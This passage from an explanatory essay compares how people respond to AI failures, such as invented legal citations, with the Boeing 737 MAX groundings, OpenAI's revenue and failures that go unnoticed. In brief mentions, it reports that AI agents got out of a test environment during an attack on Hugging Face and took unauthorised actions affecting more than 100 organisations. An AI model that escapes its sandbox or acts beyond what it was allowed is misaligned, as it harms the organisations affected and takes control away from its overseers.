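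Other lawyers and people representing themselves kept filing material invented by AI. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public list of court decisions about such material. The list had reached about 500 decisions by November 2025, when he was finding two or three more a day. At that rate, the total would have passed 1,000 by the summer of 2026.

The penalties have become more severe. In May 2025, two law firms in California had to pay about $31,000 over a brief with invented citations. In July, a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case and publicly reprimanded them, reasoning that fines and embarrassment weren't deterring people.

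A rough calculation suggests why a small fine might not persuade lawyers to check citations. Suppose a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, checking every citation in a brief takes her an hour, and she believes 1% of AI-drafted briefs contain an invented case. If someone always catches the invented case and the fine is $5,000, she expects to lose $50 by not checking. A fine of $31,000 raises her expected loss to $310, just enough to justify the hour. Checking is worthwhile at much lower error rates if she also counts the harm to her client and her reputation, and if she only does a quick search to see whether each case exists, which might take 15 minutes, or $75 of her time.

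More lawyers now use AI, and opponents and judges know to look for invented cases, so the growing list of incidents doesn't mean that lawyers have become more careless. US federal trial courts alone receive several hundred thousand new civil cases a year, so the known incidents involve a tiny share of filings. Nobody knows how many lawyers started checking after reading about the New York case, because briefs with correct citations don't get news coverage.

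Court searches also catch invented cases much better than real cases that the AI has misdescribed, because an opponent has to read the judgment to notice a misdescription. If lawyers respond by checking only that each case exists, they will let the misdescribed cases through.

### Aircraft grounded for 20 months and for three weeks

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, software had pushed the aircraft's nose down because one sensor gave a wrong reading. The software wasn't AI, but 737 MAX pilots depended on it, and many of them didn't know it existed before the first crash.

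After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sent airlines instructions on how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft keep flying. Soon afterwards, the FAA estimated in an internal analysis that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it judged that the instructions would control the danger while Boeing changed the software. The second crash happened five months after the first, and within three days authorities around the world, including the FAA, had grounded the fleet.

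One crash can have many explanations, such as poor maintenance or pilot error. Two similar crashes of a new aircraft in five months make a shared cause much more likely, just as a second mistake left the bank manager almost certain that his system was flawed. But the FAA already had its estimate before the second crash, and it delayed acting because it trusted a partial remedy.

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX lasted 20 months in the United States. Boeing changed the software to compare readings from two sensors, and the FAA required new pilot training. Airlines began flying the aircraft again within weeks of the grounding's end, and Ryanair ordered 75 more.

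In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 soon after take-off, and the FAA grounded 171 aircraft. The fault came from how workers had assembled that aircraft, so inspectors could check which others had it, whereas in 2019 every aircraft had the same faulty design. Each inspection took hours, and the first aircraft returned to service about three weeks after the accident.

As in the 2019 case, a fault in an AI model affects every copy. Developers can send a repair to every user at once, which is much quicker than rewiring aircraft, but they may find it harder to prove that the repair worked. Users can also keep an AI system for some tasks and drop it for others, whereas an airline can't use only the safe part of an aircraft.

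The comparison between the 737 MAX and AI products is weakest on who decides whether a product is used. Passengers can't inspect aircraft software, and many don't check which aircraft they will board, so the 737 MAX's return is better evidence of how regulators and airlines judged it than of public trust. For most AI products, no authority has the FAA's power to stop use everywhere and set the conditions for return, though the order on Fable 5 came close for 18 days.

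### Did customers leave OpenAI?

The attack on Hugging Face does not appear to have driven customers away from OpenAI. The company's sales in the third quarter of 2026 (July to September) grew by nearly 50% over the previous quarter, to $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The figure comes from an unnamed person familiar with an investor call, and OpenAI declined to comment. Anthropic, which had also reported incidents and had withdrawn its best model for part of June, took in about $17 billion, 47% more than in the second quarter.

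The number of people using ChatGPT didn't fall either. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) cites a press report that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users, slightly more than in the previous quarter. That implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users. OpenAI also hasn't confirmed these figures publicly.

Later reports are less positive. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) says that annualised revenue, the current rate of sales extended over a year, was the same at the end of November as two months earlier, and that the company was nearly 20% below its own projections for the quarter. This report is also unconfirmed. An earlier report had put annualised revenue at about $70 billion, but Blake's *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (2026) attributes the lower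 figure partly to different accounting, so it doesn't necessarily mean that customers left.

Growth therefore seems to have stalled just after the second pause and the cancelled release. Customers may have become warier, but there are other explanations. OpenAI had no GPT-6.1 Astra to sell in October, had been cutting prices aggressively, and faced strong competition. Even if sales stayed flat, a pace of $50 billion a year would bring in $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, 25% more than in the third. That looks like disappointing growth rather than customers suddenly leaving in large numbers.

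Revenue also doesn't show whether customers check outputs more. A company that wanted to do less checking itself might even pay OpenAI more, because it could use a second AI system to review the first one's output.

Most customers also had little reason to react. The attack showed that agents with powerful tools could get out of a test environment. That was important to companies that let AI agents operate freely on their own networks, but it was barely evidence about the error rate in letters drafted with ChatGPT. A report that the model had been inventing figures in one summary in twenty would have concerned nearly everyone. Nothing so broad and so relevant to ordinary work became public in any of these cases, so they don't show how users would respond if it did.

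In October OpenAI released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Terra, for high-volume tasks such as invoice processing and data entry. If users broadly lost confidence in its accuracy, they could stop using AI for those tasks faster than they would stop using it to draft contracts.

### The failures that nobody hears about

Lists of famous failures are a biased sample. Suppose that 1,000 firms each have an AI failure, of which 50 are severe and 950 minor. Newspapers report half of the severe failures but only 2% of the minor ones, so readers hear of 25 severe failures and 19 minor ones. If firms stop using the AI after half of the severe failures and 2% of the minor ones, they stop in about 29% of the reported cases but only 4.4% of all cases. Someone who relied only on newspapers would overestimate how often firms stop by a factor of nearly seven.

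Public evidence can also understate how far customers have pulled back. When a firm cancels its subscription after finding too many mistakes, nobody writes about it. Many such cancellations could add up to a large retreat without one visible failure. They wouldn't show in total revenue if other customers were buying enough to keep it rising.

Bajaj tried to measure how many failures go unnoticed at first. Of 36 public incidents with verifiable records, 53% were silent, meaning they came to light only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, typically weeks or months later. With so few incidents, the true share among similar cases could plausibly be from about 36% to 69%. Some of the study's categories also count as silent by definition, which raises the share. All 36 incidents became public, so the figure leaves out failures that are still hidden.

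After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI reviewed its models' past activity. By late October, it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, BNN Bloomberg reports. Some of these incidents may have been trivial, but the review prompted by one visible failure uncovered many more than the handful the public had heard about in July.

Bajaj's list also includes Horizon, the UK Post Office's accounting system, although it was conventional software. From 1999 it produced false shortfalls in branch accounts, and the authorities wrongly prosecuted more than 700 people who ran branches. Many of them had complained for years. A court found in 2019 that the software was unreliable, but widespread public anger came only with a television drama in January 2024. The Post Office was still using Horizon in 2025 because it had struggled to build a replacement.

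To find out how users respond to failures, researchers would need to choose a group of firms before anything went wrong and record each month how much AI output each firm used and how much it checked. The code review records from He and colleagues come close, but they cover only one company and a period with no visible failure.
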